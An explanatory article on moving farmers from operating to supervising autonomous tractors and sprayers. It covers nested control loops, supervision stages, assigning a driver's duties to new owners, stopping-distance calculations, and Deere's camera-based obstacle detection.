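# From operator to supervisor: human oversight of autonomous farm machinery

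## Control loops on a farm machine and the human's place in them

Autonomous farm machinery means tractors, sprayers and field robots that steer themselves, carry out a task such as tillage or planting, and stop, all with nobody in a cab. Automatic steering with a driver aboard has been common on large farms for years, but driverless operation is newer. Many farmers first saw Deere's driverless tillage working at scale in 2025, according to Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025). By late 2026, the manufacturer AGCO had developed a conversion kit that plans and carries out a simple field task with little human input, according to Mark's *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (2026).

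A person is still responsible for a farm machine when it runs autonomously. The *operator* of a conventional tractor controls it continuously, normally from its cab. A *supervisor* assigns work to an autonomous machine, watches it and intervenes when necessary, without driving it (legal definitions can be narrower). How safely a farm can replace an operator with a supervisor depends on what the operator did, much of which nobody wrote down.

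### One supervisor's spring

Quint Pottinger grows about 2,000 acres (800 hectares) of row crops around New Haven, Kentucky. During planting in 2026, his day began at about 5:30 a.m. with a text message that woke the computer on a driverless tractor, as Morgan reported in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (2026). By six he had looked through the cameras and pressed "go". The tractor then planted corn until around midnight. The family later harvested the crop with a driver in the combine.

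The small, 135-horsepower tractor has an autonomy kit from the Iowa company Sabanto, made up of a satellite receiver, obstacle sensors and video cameras. It pulls an eight-row planter 20 feet wide. According to Precision Farming Dealer's *Innovative Farmer Plants Entire Crop Autonomously*, Pottinger sold two large tractors and two 40-foot planters to make the change. A separate monitor, made by Precision Planting, shows him seed spacing, planting depth and the contact between seed and soil, and he can change settings remotely.

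*Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) describes Pottinger's plan before the season, which still had people visiting the machine. Whoever came in from that direction in the morning would check the seed and add fuel. Pottinger would check the tractor at noon, the person nearest it would check at the end of the working day, and Pottinger would check once more from home at about eleven at night. If an alert reached his iPad, he could fix the fault remotely, let planting continue, or send the tractor to a chosen spot for inspection, perhaps beside the seed tender, the vehicle that carries seed out to the planter.

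The farmer told KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency*, a public television report, that planting the corn took ten and a half days. On 840 acres, that is 80 acres a day; elsewhere he has said about 100, which may describe the better days. The figures are his own. His case is also unusual, because Kentucky's agriculture department puts him among fewer than 50 farms nationwide. But he paid full price and ran the tractor without support from a company or a research project, so his routine fairly represents what an ordinary farm has to arrange for itself.

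### Five loops, one inside another

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that keeps a machine or a job on target. A driver who sees the tractor drift off its line, turns the wheel and looks again has completed one cycle. *Autonomous field management* (Gackstetter, von Bloh and colleagues, 2023) presents managing a whole crop as the same kind of cycle, only much slower.

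Field work runs on several of these loops at once, and they are nested, with a slower loop setting the target that a faster one holds. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the international safety standard for machines with automated functions, uses the example of the height of an implement, the tool that a tractor carries or pulls. An operator can raise and lower the implement by hand, or choose a height and leave the machine to hold it, which ISO calls partially automated. An autonomous machine uses the same fast loop to hold the height, but it also closes the slower loop, choosing the height in place of the operator.

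| Loop | Rough time scale | Who closes it in manual work | Who closed it on Pottinger's farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Fractions of a second | Driver | Tractor, at a speed that Pottinger chose |
| Reaction to obstacles | About a second | Driver | Tractor while planting; Pottinger before it crossed between fields |
| Implement adjustment and work quality | Seconds to minutes | Driver | Planter for shutting off single rows; Pottinger for depth and seed rate |
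| Job planning | Hours | Driver and farmer | Pottinger and two employees |
| Crop decisions | Days, sometimes a season | Farmer | Pottinger |

In manual work, one person in the cab closes the three fastest loops and a good part of the fourth. Mann, Edet and colleagues point out in *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines* that a modern driver is already a supervisor of sorts, reading displays and also picking up information from sitting close to the machine. Nobody has to design that second source of information, but it is lost when the driver leaves the cab.

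The obstacle loop has to respond quickly, but it has more time than it would at road speeds. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical speed of farm machinery at no more than 20 km/h. At that speed a machine covers 5.6 metres per second. Pottinger's planter, at 2.8 miles an hour, covered about 1.25 metres per second.

Pottinger's work-quality loop shows how much can be left for a person to do when the tractor drives itself. At 3.5 miles an hour, the planter was not getting the seed to the right depth. Pottinger changed the gear and slowed to 2.8, which corrected the depth. The field took an hour and a half longer, but that hardly mattered with nobody in the cab. The tractor had steered well throughout, but a person had to notice that the planting was poor, work out that speed was the cause, and pick a new target for the faster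 loop to hold.

He learned job planning from experience. In the autumn of 2025, sowing winter cereals with the same kit, he began by running the tractor and dealing with fuel, seed and maintenance as each came up, which wasted time. Toward the end he was setting limits in acres so that refilling the seed, refuelling and maintenance fell due together.

Crop decisions are slower still. Gackstetter and colleagues divide them into strategic choices, such as which crop and variety to grow, and tactical choices made during the season, such as how much fertiliser to apply, when to control a pest and when to harvest. Soil sensors provide evidence for these decisions at intervals of seconds to minutes, and satellites at intervals of days. Autonomy can also affect these decisions. Pottinger gave up some land and kept other land he might have dropped, so that the tractor could move between fields without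 using public roads.

### Six stages from driving to remote supervision

The move out of the cab happens in steps, and six stages cover it:

- Stage 0: manual driving.
- Stage 1: automatic steering, with an operator in the cab who does the rest.
- Stage 2: the machine does the whole task while the operator watches from the cab.
- Stage 3: a supervisor is in the field or beside it.
- Stage 4: a remote supervisor looks after one machine.
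- Stage 5: a remote supervisor looks after several.

A stage describes one job in one place. Pottinger's planting was at stage 4, but his harvest, with a driver in the combine, was at stage 0 or 1. The planting tractor also went back to stage 0 the three or four times it had to use a public road, where driverless travel is illegal. ISO's standard likewise uses "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" to describe which functions run without an operator and for how much of the work, not as levels or categories of machine. ISO deliberately left out the six levels used for self-driving cars because farm machines and their functions vary too much for a level to determine what safety requires.

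Felske and colleagues go further and use two scales, one for driving and one for the work itself. Pottinger's tractor was well ahead on driving compared with planting. According to Miller, the software that let Pottinger watch the planter was not built for autonomy. In November 2026 Sabanto added autonomous planting support for the monitor Pottinger uses, as High Plains Journal reported in *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (2026), so the gap may be closing. Both scales matter for a machine at stage 2 or above, because a tractor that drives itself well can still sow a bad crop.

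Manufacturers have their own scale, which is easy to confuse with the stages because it also runs from 0 to 5. *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025), from AEM, the North American equipment makers' association, sorts machines by how much attention they require. At level 3, a person actively supervises every function. At level 4, the person supervises passively, and the machine stops and alerts someone when it meets an obstacle it cannot deal with. At both levels, the person may be aboard or elsewhere. A level 5 machine needs no supervision to complete its task (AEM's example is a sprayer that also refills itself), so level 5 goes beyond stage 5, where one person still watches several machines.

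The supervisor's location matters because someone may have to walk or drive to the machine. Mann and colleagues describe four positions. A supervisor driving a second machine in the field can respond fastest, but a breakdown then stops both machines. One at the field edge is free to bring supplies and make repairs. Both of these positions belong to stage 3. A supervisor in the farm office can do other work but takes longer to arrive, and one off the farm needs someone else to attend to faults. The Manitoba group compared the four positions for large grain farms and found the field edge the most workable. Pottinger skipped this position, though his employees' visits gave him some of its advantages.

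### In the loop, on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot continue without that person's input. Pottinger was in the loop each time the tractor finished one of the farms in his largest block. It waited at the crossing point and sent him views from the front, rear and side. He approved the crossing and, once the tractor was in the next field, the start of planting.

After that he was *on the loop*, meaning that the machine runs by itself and the person can step in. At first he checked it every five minutes, but he checked less often as he came to trust the text alerts. Sabanto itself recommends checking every four hours. In a remark reprinted in Precision Farming Dealer's *Best of the Web* (2026), he described watching the tractor plant while he sat in a meeting. He has also spoken of it planting all night. A supervisor who is asleep still counts as on the loop, so the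 term covers whether the machine allows a person to step in, but not what that person knows. The related term "out of the loop" is even less precise. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found that researchers used it constantly without agreeing on its meaning.

Mann and colleagues adopt the human-factors researcher Endsley's definition of a person's *situation awareness* as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. At the eleven o'clock check, Pottinger sees the seed level on a screen, understands how many more acres it will plant, and anticipates that it will run out before morning. He therefore sets the tractor to go to the seed tender when the seed gets low. If he only saw the level, without understanding or anticipating what would follow, the planter would be idle by breakfast.

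The *operating domain* is the set of fields, tasks, speeds, weather, light and human presence for which someone has approved autonomous work. Felske and colleagues give a seeding example in which the machine may work alone under these conditions: loamy soil, daylight, a satellite correction signal for precise positioning, and slopes of no more than 5 degrees. Night planting would need a separate approval, even on the same field with the same tractor. Conditions that the operating domain doesn't mention are forbidden under a restrictive reading but allowed under a permissive one, so a farm needs to choose a reading to know its limits.

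*Review of Technologies, Regulations and Operating Standards* (Baillie, Torrance and colleagues, 2020) recommends starting with a narrow, structured domain and widening it, as makers of driverless cars did. Pottinger began similarly, by asking for a demonstration with a ten-foot seed drill before he bought anything. He knew that Sabanto had been testing in wide, square fields in Montana, and his own boundaries follow creeks.

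The *safe state* is the condition a machine enters when it cannot continue safely, usually standing still with the implement disengaged. For example, a planter that loses its position signal mid-pass should halt and stop sowing. Stopping is a much easier solution in a field than on a motorway because farm machines move slowly. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) lists systems that fail to the safe state among the controls that limit harm once something has gone wrong. Preventive measures, such as lowering speed, reducing the working area, or not working in bad weather, come earlier in the code's order.

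### Why people leave the fast loops first

Steering was automated first because it is the easiest control loop to specify. The target is a line on a map, a receiver measures the error many times a second, and the size of the error largely determines the correction. People also steer poorly over a fourteen-hour day. Once the driver has left the cab, nobody in a farmhouse can correct the steering within a fraction of a second through a camera, a radio link and a touchscreen.

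The slow loops, by contrast, give a remote person time to close them and are hard to reduce to a rule. Mann and colleagues keep people in charge of planning field operations, allocating resources and coordinating machines because high-level reasoning is still difficult to automate. Mistakes in these loops also do more harm. The next correction removes a steering error of a few centimetres, but Gackstetter and colleagues warn that a wrong decision about pesticides can destroy the whole yield. They favour having software handle routine work while the farmer takes part in high-impact decisions such as pest control. They also note that emotion and too much information distort human judgement, and that an algorithm is, at least in theory, free of those faults.

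Speed does not fully explain which loops were automated first. Reacting to obstacles is nearly as fast as steering, yet it stayed with the driver long after steering was automated, while slower jobs such as shutting off single planter rows became automatic. Obstacles were harder to automate because reacting to them depends on perception. Baillie and colleagues found in 2020 that recent tractors had most of what full autonomy requires, except the ability to recognise what was around them. Telling a child from a tall weed in dust is much harder than measuring the distance to a line, and whether the operator can leave the cab depends more on the obstacle loop than on steering.

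A supervisor on the loop needs reliable information. Someone who checks the planter every four hours relies on alerts the rest of the time, and cannot tell from a silent phone whether the planter is running well or a message never left the field. At 2.8 miles an hour, a 20-foot planter covers nearly seven acres an hour, so a depth fault that raises no alert could spoil about 27 acres between checks.

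The machine must also act reliably until a human can intervene. That may take a few seconds for someone at the field edge with a stop button, or most of a night for someone in bed. A person who steps out from a hedge in front of the tractor depends only on the machine's response, however good the supervisor's screen is.

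## Listing the driver's duties and assigning each to a new owner

Before a farm takes the driver out of the tractor cab, it should list everything the driver does and name a new owner for each duty. A job description might mention steering, filling the tank and keeping records. A good driver also hears a bearing start to fail, feels the wheels slip on a wet patch and notices a child at the gate. These duties are easy to forget because nobody ever assigned them.

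The usual method is a *task analysis*, which breaks a job into tasks and records what triggers each one, what the person needs to know and what they then do. One field job is enough to begin with. *Description of the operator's tasks with a tractor-implement combination* uses three levels to model the operator's work in stubble cultivation, the shallow tillage that follows harvest, as a basis for automating more of it.

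*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns that automating whenever feasible is a poor rule and may even weaken the overall capacity to respond, although it would be quicker to buy the machine and leave people with whatever it can't do. The paper identifies a particular problem when an active controller becomes a passive monitor but other people still hold that person responsible for the result. A farmer whose sprayer works alone beside a neighbour's vegetables is in that position.

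### What a sprayer operator looks at

Drivers can describe much of their work, but a good deal of their looking around is habit, so it helps to watch them as well as ask. In *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Edet and Mann (2020) filmed a sprayer operator's head and eye movements as he worked. They identified nine "look zones", the distinct areas that occupied his visual attention. He spent 39% of his time looking at the zone ahead of the sprayer.

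Mann and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found seven zones for operators of seeding machines and four for a sprayer with a navigation aid. The number depends on the machine and on where the researchers draw the boundaries, but every list includes the field ahead and the implement. The 39% figure comes from a single operator, and looking time is a poor guide to importance because a one-second glance at the gate may be the most important of the day.

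Edet and Mann then showed ten short clips of a working sprayer to 29 people with at least two years' experience of the job, and asked what they learned from each. From the view ahead, 14 concluded that it was too windy to spray, eight mentioned staying on track, and only three mentioned obstacles. From the view of the right boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles, 11 noted that no nozzle was plugged and eight mentioned the boom's height. Around 80% rated each of these two views highly important.

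The question was open, so a low count means that few operators thought to mention something, though more might have been able to see it. Even so, about half of these experienced operators watched the view ahead and did not say it was too windy. A farm that wants a remote supervisor to judge the wind should probably fit a wind sensor as well as a camera.

Several clips gave the viewers very little information. Nineteen of the 29 got none from a view along the left side of the sprayer and the crop beside it, and 17 got none from a view of the tank. But cameras can also show what the driver could not see from the seat. Nine viewers noticed spray drift (droplets blowing off target) in a view of the field behind the machine, where most of them don't normally look. Of the 28 who don't normally have a view from the air, 82% thought it would be useful. For a few duties, then, the remote supervisor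 could be better placed than the driver was.

Experience also affected the answers. Operators with less than five years in the job described the view ahead in terms of turning, speed and track, while those with more than 15 years mentioned wind and obstacles. The groups were small, but the difference is a reason to include the farm's most experienced driver in the task analysis.

Video clips capture little of what a driver hears or feels. *Design of a Teleoperation User Interface for Shared Control* (2023) lists this change in the kind of information reaching the operator among the main design problems of moving control out of the cab. Mann and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that operators often detect a fault from a change in the machine's sound. The Manitoba group has tried to give a computer the same ability. It recorded a John Deere combine harvesting canola and trained a neural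 network to distinguish between the engine running, threshing, and threshing at 80% of capacity. With long enough samples, the network was right 99% of the time. However, all the recordings came from one crop under identical conditions, and none of the three categories was a fault, so the system is still far from replacing a driver who can hear a bearing fail.

### How the duties change under supervision

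A list of the driver's duties does not cover everything the supervisor will do. *Machine operation task analysis* (2022), from TU Dresden in Germany, breaks down the operator's changed job on highly automated farm machines and examines how frequent and severe each activity is and what it requires of the person. The operator does less direct control and more monitoring and planning. The work also becomes less even, because nobody can schedule the problems that need a person.

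A farm's list of duties is more useful if it records how often each duty arises and how much harm a failure could do. A driver corrects the steering all day, and one poor correction does little harm. The same driver may have to brake for a child once in a career, and failing to do so could be fatal. Machines tend to take over the frequent duties, which leaves the supervisor with rare ones and little practice at them. When a duty is rare and a failure could do serious harm, telling someone to stay alert is weak protection, and an automatic response or a check at a fixed time is better.

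Some of the supervisor's duties are new. *How do conducive forms of interaction contribute to the mastery of CPPS requirements?*, a TU Dresden doctoral project on these machines, describes interventions in which the operator has to diagnose the problem, decide what to do and sometimes take manual control. The machine provides only limited information about the cause. The project also reports that many farm operators have had no formal training and that current courses could not fully prepare them for such machines.

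*Mobile Agricultural Systems*, another page from the same university, predicts that supervising operators will need fewer qualifications as the technology develops, even as their work shifts from routine tasks to management and problem-solving. These predictions are hard to reconcile. Someone who sees the machine only when it has failed needs to understand it at least as well as its former driver did, so a farm should add training to the list rather than expect to need less.

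The uneven workload is itself a problem. Metzger (2026), in a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes operators of automated farm machinery as alternating between mental underload and overload. In response, he developed an assistance system that monitors and regulates the operator's mental strain, using measures such as eye tracking, and tested it in a simulated combine cab.

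### Four functions inside each duty

An assignment needs to specify which parts of a duty the machine does, because it can do some and leave the rest to a person. "The machine looks after the seeder" is too vague. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a model that divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

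Bashiri and Mann (2014), in *Heart Rate Variability in Response to Task Automation in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the model to an air seeder, an implement that places seed and fertiliser in the soil. The driver has to keep settings such as seeding depth, fan speed and tool pressure within an acceptable range. In a simulator built around a real tractor cab, the computer took over one more function at each level, and the settings went wrong at random times. Bashiri and Mann (2015), in *Impact of Automation on Drivers' Performance in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, reported how quickly and how accurately the drivers responded:

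| Function the computer added | What happened when tool pressure was wrong | Average reaction time (seconds) | Average errors per 12-minute run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The driver had to spot it on the display | 2.04 | 0.63 |
| Gathering information | A flashing box appeared around the reading | 2.25 | 1.30 |
| Analysing | A message named the fault | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| Deciding | A message told the driver to increase the pressure | 1.46 | 1.10 |
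| Acting | The computer corrected it and told the driver afterwards | 0.66 | 0.03 |

The functions overlap a little in practice. For example, a box that flashes when a reading leaves its range already involves some analysis.

Bashiri and Mann concluded that reaction times and errors both fell as automation increased, but their average error counts did not fall steadily. Drivers made about twice as many errors with a flashing box or a message as they did with no help. Only full automation brought the number down, when the computer was making the corrections. The 0.66 seconds is likewise the simulator's own delay, not a human reaction time. The researchers attributed the low number of errors without help mainly to differences between individuals, which isn't very convincing because every participant drove at all five levels. Perhaps some drivers responded to the prompts by adjusting a setting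 before working out which way it should go, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

When a farm assigns a duty to both a person and a machine, it has to check how well they perform it together, because partial automation may not be safer than none.

### What automatic steering changed in the cab

The same experiment tested automatic steering with 30 students aged 18 to 25, who had driven tractors for 7.7 years on average. Half steered by hand while looking after the seeder, and the other half had automatic steering.

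Drivers reacted to a wrong setting in 1.71 seconds on average with automatic steering and 1.96 seconds without it, excluding runs in which the computer corrected the seeder itself. They made 50 errors with automatic steering and 76 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, although with 15 drivers in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Automatic steering did significantly reduce one kind of error, missed or mistimed adjustments. It also seemed to help drivers use the messages. When a message named the fault, drivers with automatic steering made 0.47 errors per run, compared with 1.8 for those steering by hand.

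Heart measurements did not clearly show that automatic steering reduced mental workload. None of the 15 measures that Bashiri and Mann analysed differed significantly between the two groups, and they found heart rate to be an inconsistent indicator of workload in general. In *Effects of task automation on the mental workload and situation awareness*, the thesis that brought the experiments together, Bashiri found that automatic steering reduced the demand on drivers' attention but had no effect on the other two components of situation awareness.

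Automating the seeder had a larger effect. Situation awareness rose as the computer provided more help, but fell back to about the no-help level when the computer also carried out the actions. Average mental workload fell by 18% at that level of automation. These drivers had a poor grasp of what was going on even though they were sitting in the cab in front of a display that reported every correction, so a supervisor several miles away is unlikely to do better.

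The drivers were students working in a simulator for 12 minutes at a time, and Bashiri and Mann caution against applying the results to highly skilled operators or to other machines. A real day in the field is far longer and duller. But the drop in awareness still matters when assigning duties. Once the machine gathers the information, analyses it, decides and acts, the farm can't rely on a person to notice its mistakes, so checking for them has to be assigned to someone as a separate duty.

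### Ten duties on a sprayer

The table below is a worked example for a self-propelled sprayer at stage 4, with the supervisor in the farm office and an employee close to the field. Another farm might reasonably choose different owners.

| Duty | How the driver did it | New owner | What the new owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the line and the old wheel tracks | Watched the ground ahead | Machine | A reliable position signal |
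| Stop for a person, animal or object | Looked around and braked | Machine | Sensors that cover the boom ends as well as the front |
| Confirm that the field is empty and the gates are shut | Saw this while driving in | Check before the start | A named person who goes to look |
| Stop spraying when the wind is too strong | Watched the crop and the spray | Machine | A wind sensor and a limit set in advance |
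| Decide whether to resume after a stop for wind | Waited and judged | Remote supervisor | Wind readings, a forecast and a map of what lies downwind |
| Keep the boom at the right height | Glanced along it and adjusted it | Machine | Height sensors |
| Notice a blocked nozzle | Looked at the spray pattern | Machine | A sensor that can identify the nozzle |
| Refill the tank and clear blocked nozzles | Climbed down and did it | Person in the field | Training and protective clothing |
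| Confirm the chemical, the dose and the field | Remembered mixing the tank | Check before the start | A written job sheet to compare with the tank and the machine's settings |
| Hear or feel a bearing starting to fail | Noticed a new noise or vibration | **Nobody** | |

Some of these rows came from splitting a single duty so that each part has one owner. "Watch the wind" became two rows because a machine can apply a fixed limit, but the decision to resume depends on things the limit leaves out, such as a forecast of stronger gusts or a school downwind.

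The two rows about people in the field also belong together. Someone can check for walkers before the start, but that can't protect a person who arrives ten minutes later, so the machine has to be able to stop by itself. In *Driverless*, the German occupational safety body KAN reports a call for safer design of these machines to protect workers and third parties. The list therefore has to cover people who have no connection to the farm and don't know its rules.

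A person still has to refill the tank. Curtis, Pratt and colleagues, in *Autonomous Refilling System for Industrial Agricultural Sprayers (AGCO)*, identified refilling as the limitation preventing a fully autonomous version of AGCO's already highly automated sprayers. The employee who comes to refill the tank can also do other useful work during the visit.

### The duty that nobody owns

The bearing in the last row shows the typical error. The driver used to hear a change in pitch, stop and find a hot bearing. Now the supervisor sees normal readings for engine temperature and oil pressure, because neither measures the bearing's condition. The employee who fills the tank assumes the supervisor would have been alerted to a problem. The sprayer may run for weeks without trouble, so nobody has reason to question the arrangement until the bearing seizes or, in a dry crop, starts a fire.

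The farm can fill the empty row in several ways. It can fit a temperature sensor and assign the duty to the machine, have the employee check the bearing with a hand-held thermometer at each refill, or have a mechanic replace the bearing after a fixed number of hours. The cheapest option may well be good enough, provided the farm assigns the duty to a specific person or system.

Writing "remote supervisor" in every empty row would not ensure that each duty gets done, because a supervisor can only deal with problems that come to his or her attention. If no microphone picks up a noise, making the supervisor responsible for it leaves the duty undone and the supervisor open to blame. Someone still has to deal with problems that nobody foresaw, and the TU Dresden project describes the operator as filling the gap between what the machine can do and what the field demands.

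A duty can also be left out when it falls between two that have owners. In the table, the machine detects a blocked nozzle and the employee clears it, but nobody decides whether the sprayer should stop at once or finish the pass, and nobody calls the employee. Of the four functions, gathering, analysing and acting have owners, but deciding does not. Adding a row that assigns the decision and the call to the supervisor solves the problem.

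Other duties disappear because the driver did them in the course of another task. Edet and Mann found that 28 of their 29 viewers do not normally look at the underside of the sprayer while working, yet nine of them used the clip of it to check for leaks. A driver would presumably find a leak after climbing down to refill. The employee who now refills the sprayer will look underneath only if that check is part of the job.

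One way to find these gaps is to run the job at stage 2 for a couple of weeks while the operator watches from the cab and writes down everything he or she notices that no sensor, alert or scheduled check has picked up. Because awareness fell so far in Bashiri's simulator when the computer did everything, the operator should fill in a sheet at set times rather than just be told to watch. Each entry that matters becomes a new row in the table. A couple of weeks won't reveal every rare fault, so it also makes sense to check the farm's repair records and ask how the driver discovered each breakdown.

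Edet (2021), in *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers*, similarly combined a survey of the farming community, interviews with designers of automated systems, and field and laboratory experiments to establish what a sprayer's supervisor needs to know. A farm can do something comparable on a small scale by showing its table to the dealer and to the people who will do the work. The dealer may know that the model lacks a sensor the farm is relying on.

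Each duty's owner also has to be available whenever the machine is working. If the employee in the example goes home at six and the sprayer runs until ten, nobody can refill it, clear a nozzle or feel whether a bearing is hot for four hours. The farm has to arrange a second shift, give those duties to someone else, or stop the sprayer at six.

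## Making the machine able to stop and check its work by itself

In the sprayer example, the machine has to stop by itself for people, animals and objects. Even a supervisor with a perfect camera view would act too late, because a tractor covers many metres in the time it takes a person to notice a hazard, understand it and press a button. The machine also has to detect when its own work is poor between the supervisor's checks.

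### Why a remote supervisor cannot prevent a collision

A machine's stopping distance has two parts. It travels at full speed until the brakes take hold, and then travels further while it slows down:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

*Firefly*, a paper on a heat sensor that detects people near factory vehicles, uses the same sum to work out how far away the sensor has to detect someone.

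For example, a tractor travelling at 10 km/h (2.78 m/s) might brake at 2 m/s², losing 2 metres per second of speed every second. If it reacts by itself in half a second, it stops in 3.3 metres. If a remote supervisor takes five seconds to act, the tractor travels about 14 metres before it starts braking.

| Speed | Who reacts | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
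| 10 km/h | Machine, after 0.5 s | 1.4 m | 1.9 m | 3.3 m |
| 10 km/h | Remote supervisor, after 5 s | 13.9 m | 1.9 m | 15.8 m |
| 20 km/h | Machine, after 0.5 s | 2.8 m | 7.7 m | 10.5 m |
| 20 km/h | Remote supervisor, after 5 s | 27.8 m | 7.7 m | 35.5 m |

If someone steps out 10 metres in front of a tractor travelling at 10 km/h, the machine can stop by itself with more than 6 metres to spare. If it relies on the supervisor alone, it reaches the person after 3.6 seconds, still at full speed, before the supervisor acts. A very quick supervisor who acted within two seconds would stop it in 7.5 metres, but only if they were watching that camera when the person stepped out.

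At 20 km/h, even the machine needs slightly more than 10 metres to stop. Some field robots go that fast. *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* describes tracking a robot developed by the German manufacturers Krone and Lemken as it crossed a stubble field at up to 20 km/h, though with no implement attached.

Half a second is a reasonable figure for the machine's delay. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a British test procedure for small and medium-sized farm robots, allows at most 0.5 seconds between detecting an obstacle and starting to respond. But the limit excludes the time taken to detect the obstacle, so a robot could pass after taking two seconds to recognise a person in plain view.

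The braking figure is less certain. *Firefly* cites a forklift that needs up to 2.2 metres to brake from 5 km/h on dry concrete, whereas a deceleration of 2 m/s² would stop it in half a metre. A tractor that braked as gently as the forklift would need almost 9 metres from 10 km/h, not counting the distance it travels before braking starts. A farm should therefore measure the stopping distance with its heaviest implement, on the steepest and slipperiest ground in the operating domain. If the distance is too long, the farm can reduce the tractor's speed, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

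The five-second figure also assumes that the supervisor is paying attention. Marea de Koning, a researcher at Tampere University in Finland, considers it impractical to rely on people to intervene in autonomous machinery. The university's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024) summarises the argument, which de Koning and colleagues published in *Safety Science*. Automation can measurably worsen human performance through boredom, confusion, loss of situation awareness and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. De Koning concludes that the machine has to be able to manage its own behaviour safely.

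The summary gives reasons but no measurements, though the reasons fit Bashiri's simulator results, in which drivers' situation awareness fell when the computer did everything. De Koning also holds that nobody can anticipate every hazard. This is as much a problem for the machine as for the supervisor, because the machine may not stop for something its designers never considered. Under De Koning's argument, the supervisor still has a job, but only making decisions that can wait while the machine stands still.

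### How Deere's tillage tractor decides to stop

Deere's driverless tillage system shows how a machine can close the obstacle loop without a person. Miller, in *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, describes an early version on the 8R tractor, which had six pairs of cameras looking in all directions. It works in these steps:

1. The two cameras in a pair photograph the same scene from slightly different positions. A near object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, which lets the computer calculate how far away it is.
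2. A processor on the tractor assigns each pixel to a class, such as ground, sky or tree. It relies on patterns learned from labelled photographs and takes about 100 milliseconds.
3. If there is something in the way that the tractor may not drive over, or that the system doesn't recognise, the processor sends a request to stop.
4. The tractor's own controls carry out the stop.

Stopping for unknown objects is the most important feature of this design. Deere's tractor must recognise what is ahead as safe to keep driving, so an overturned quad bike should stop it even if no quad bike appeared in the training images. A system that stopped only for hazards it recognised would have to be trained on every hazard in advance.

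Classification takes 100 milliseconds, during which the tractor moves 28 centimetres at 10 km/h. That is a fifth of the half-second in the calculation, and the other 400 milliseconds are for capturing the image, confirming the result and applying the brakes. The radio link adds no delay, because all of this happens on the tractor.

A driverless tractor also needs a *geofence*, a virtual boundary around the area where it may work. The tractor compares its satellite position with the boundary and stops if it is about to cross. Cameras are a poor substitute because the soil may look the same on both sides of a property line. A geofence doesn't replace cameras either, since it can't detect a person who walks into the field. The boundary has to be far enough from hazards such as roads and ditches for the tractor to stop in time. In the 20 km/h example, that means at least 10.5 metres, plus room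 for the implement to swing. The distance can be shorter if the tractor slows down near the edge.

*Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a French test of this ability. The test field is shaped roughly like a whale, with both sharp and blunt corners, and in one part of the test the robot receives a route that crosses the boundary. This is a better check than a sensible route in a rectangular field, which a robot could complete without a working geofence.

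### What changed in 2025 and what Deere sells in 2026

Deere's second-generation system, introduced in January 2025, has 16 cameras and calculates depth more accurately at long range. Deere's Matt Potter said that seeing further lets the tractor drive 40% faster and pull implements twice as wide (Miller, 2025, *Deere Reveals New Autonomous Tech*). The version for orchard tractors also has lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

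The tractor's safe speed depends on how far its cameras can see, because it has to be able to stop within that distance. By the stopping-distance formula, a 40% increase in the example tractor's speed, from 10 to 14 km/h, raises its stopping distance by more than 70%, from 3.3 to 5.7 metres. With a wider implement, the cameras also have to watch for people further to each side.

John Deere (2025) offered the system as an upgrade for 8R and 8RX tractors from the mid-2020 model year or newer, and for 9R and 9RX tractors from 2022 or newer. The cameras sit on the cab roof and cover the tractor and the tillage tool. Dealers expected to have the system in autumn 2025, but in November DTN's *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (2025) reported that it was still on limited release, with only a small number of farms using it.

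Deere has offered more tools for 2026 with the necessary components already fitted. High Plains Journal's *John Deere expands model year 2027 tillage portfolio with new sizes* lists a combination ripper, which loosens deep soil, and field cultivators 64 and 69 feet wide. Upgrade kits for field cultivators were already available, and Deere planned to open orders for ripper kits in the summer.

Deere calls these tools and the matching tractors "autonomy ready", but a tractor sold this way still needs the camera system to run autonomously. On its autonomous tractor page, Deere said that orders "will open up soon". Buyers may want to check whether the price includes the cameras. Tillage is the only job on offer so far, although the head of Deere's Blue River subsidiary said in January 2025 that these tractors would also be able to plant and haul grain.

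### Birds, false stops and missed detections

Deere's engineers had not expected so many birds. The early tractor had a rule to stop for unknown objects, so it kept stopping for birds, which sometimes stayed where they were. According to Miller, Deere added a class called "floaters" to the labelled images and set the tractor to keep going when it detected one, because the birds would fly away.

Deere collects the images for this kind of training from working tractors, with the growers' permission. At the time of Miller's article, it had about 500 million images, of which about 500,000 had labels. Each time a tractor stops, Deere can save the image, label it and use it to train the next version of the software. Miller doesn't report how many times tractors stopped for birds before and after the change.

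This method finds false stops more easily than missed detections. A tractor that stops for a bird leaves a record of where and why it stopped, but one that passes a metre from a sleeping dog without detecting it records nothing unusual. Deere also runs a program that searches for new and interesting images, which may catch some missed detections. A more direct check is to put dummies in a field and count how many the machine misses.

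The new class also created a small risk that the software would mistake part of a person for a bird and instruct the tractor to keep going. Every exception that reduces false stops therefore needs its own test for missed detections.

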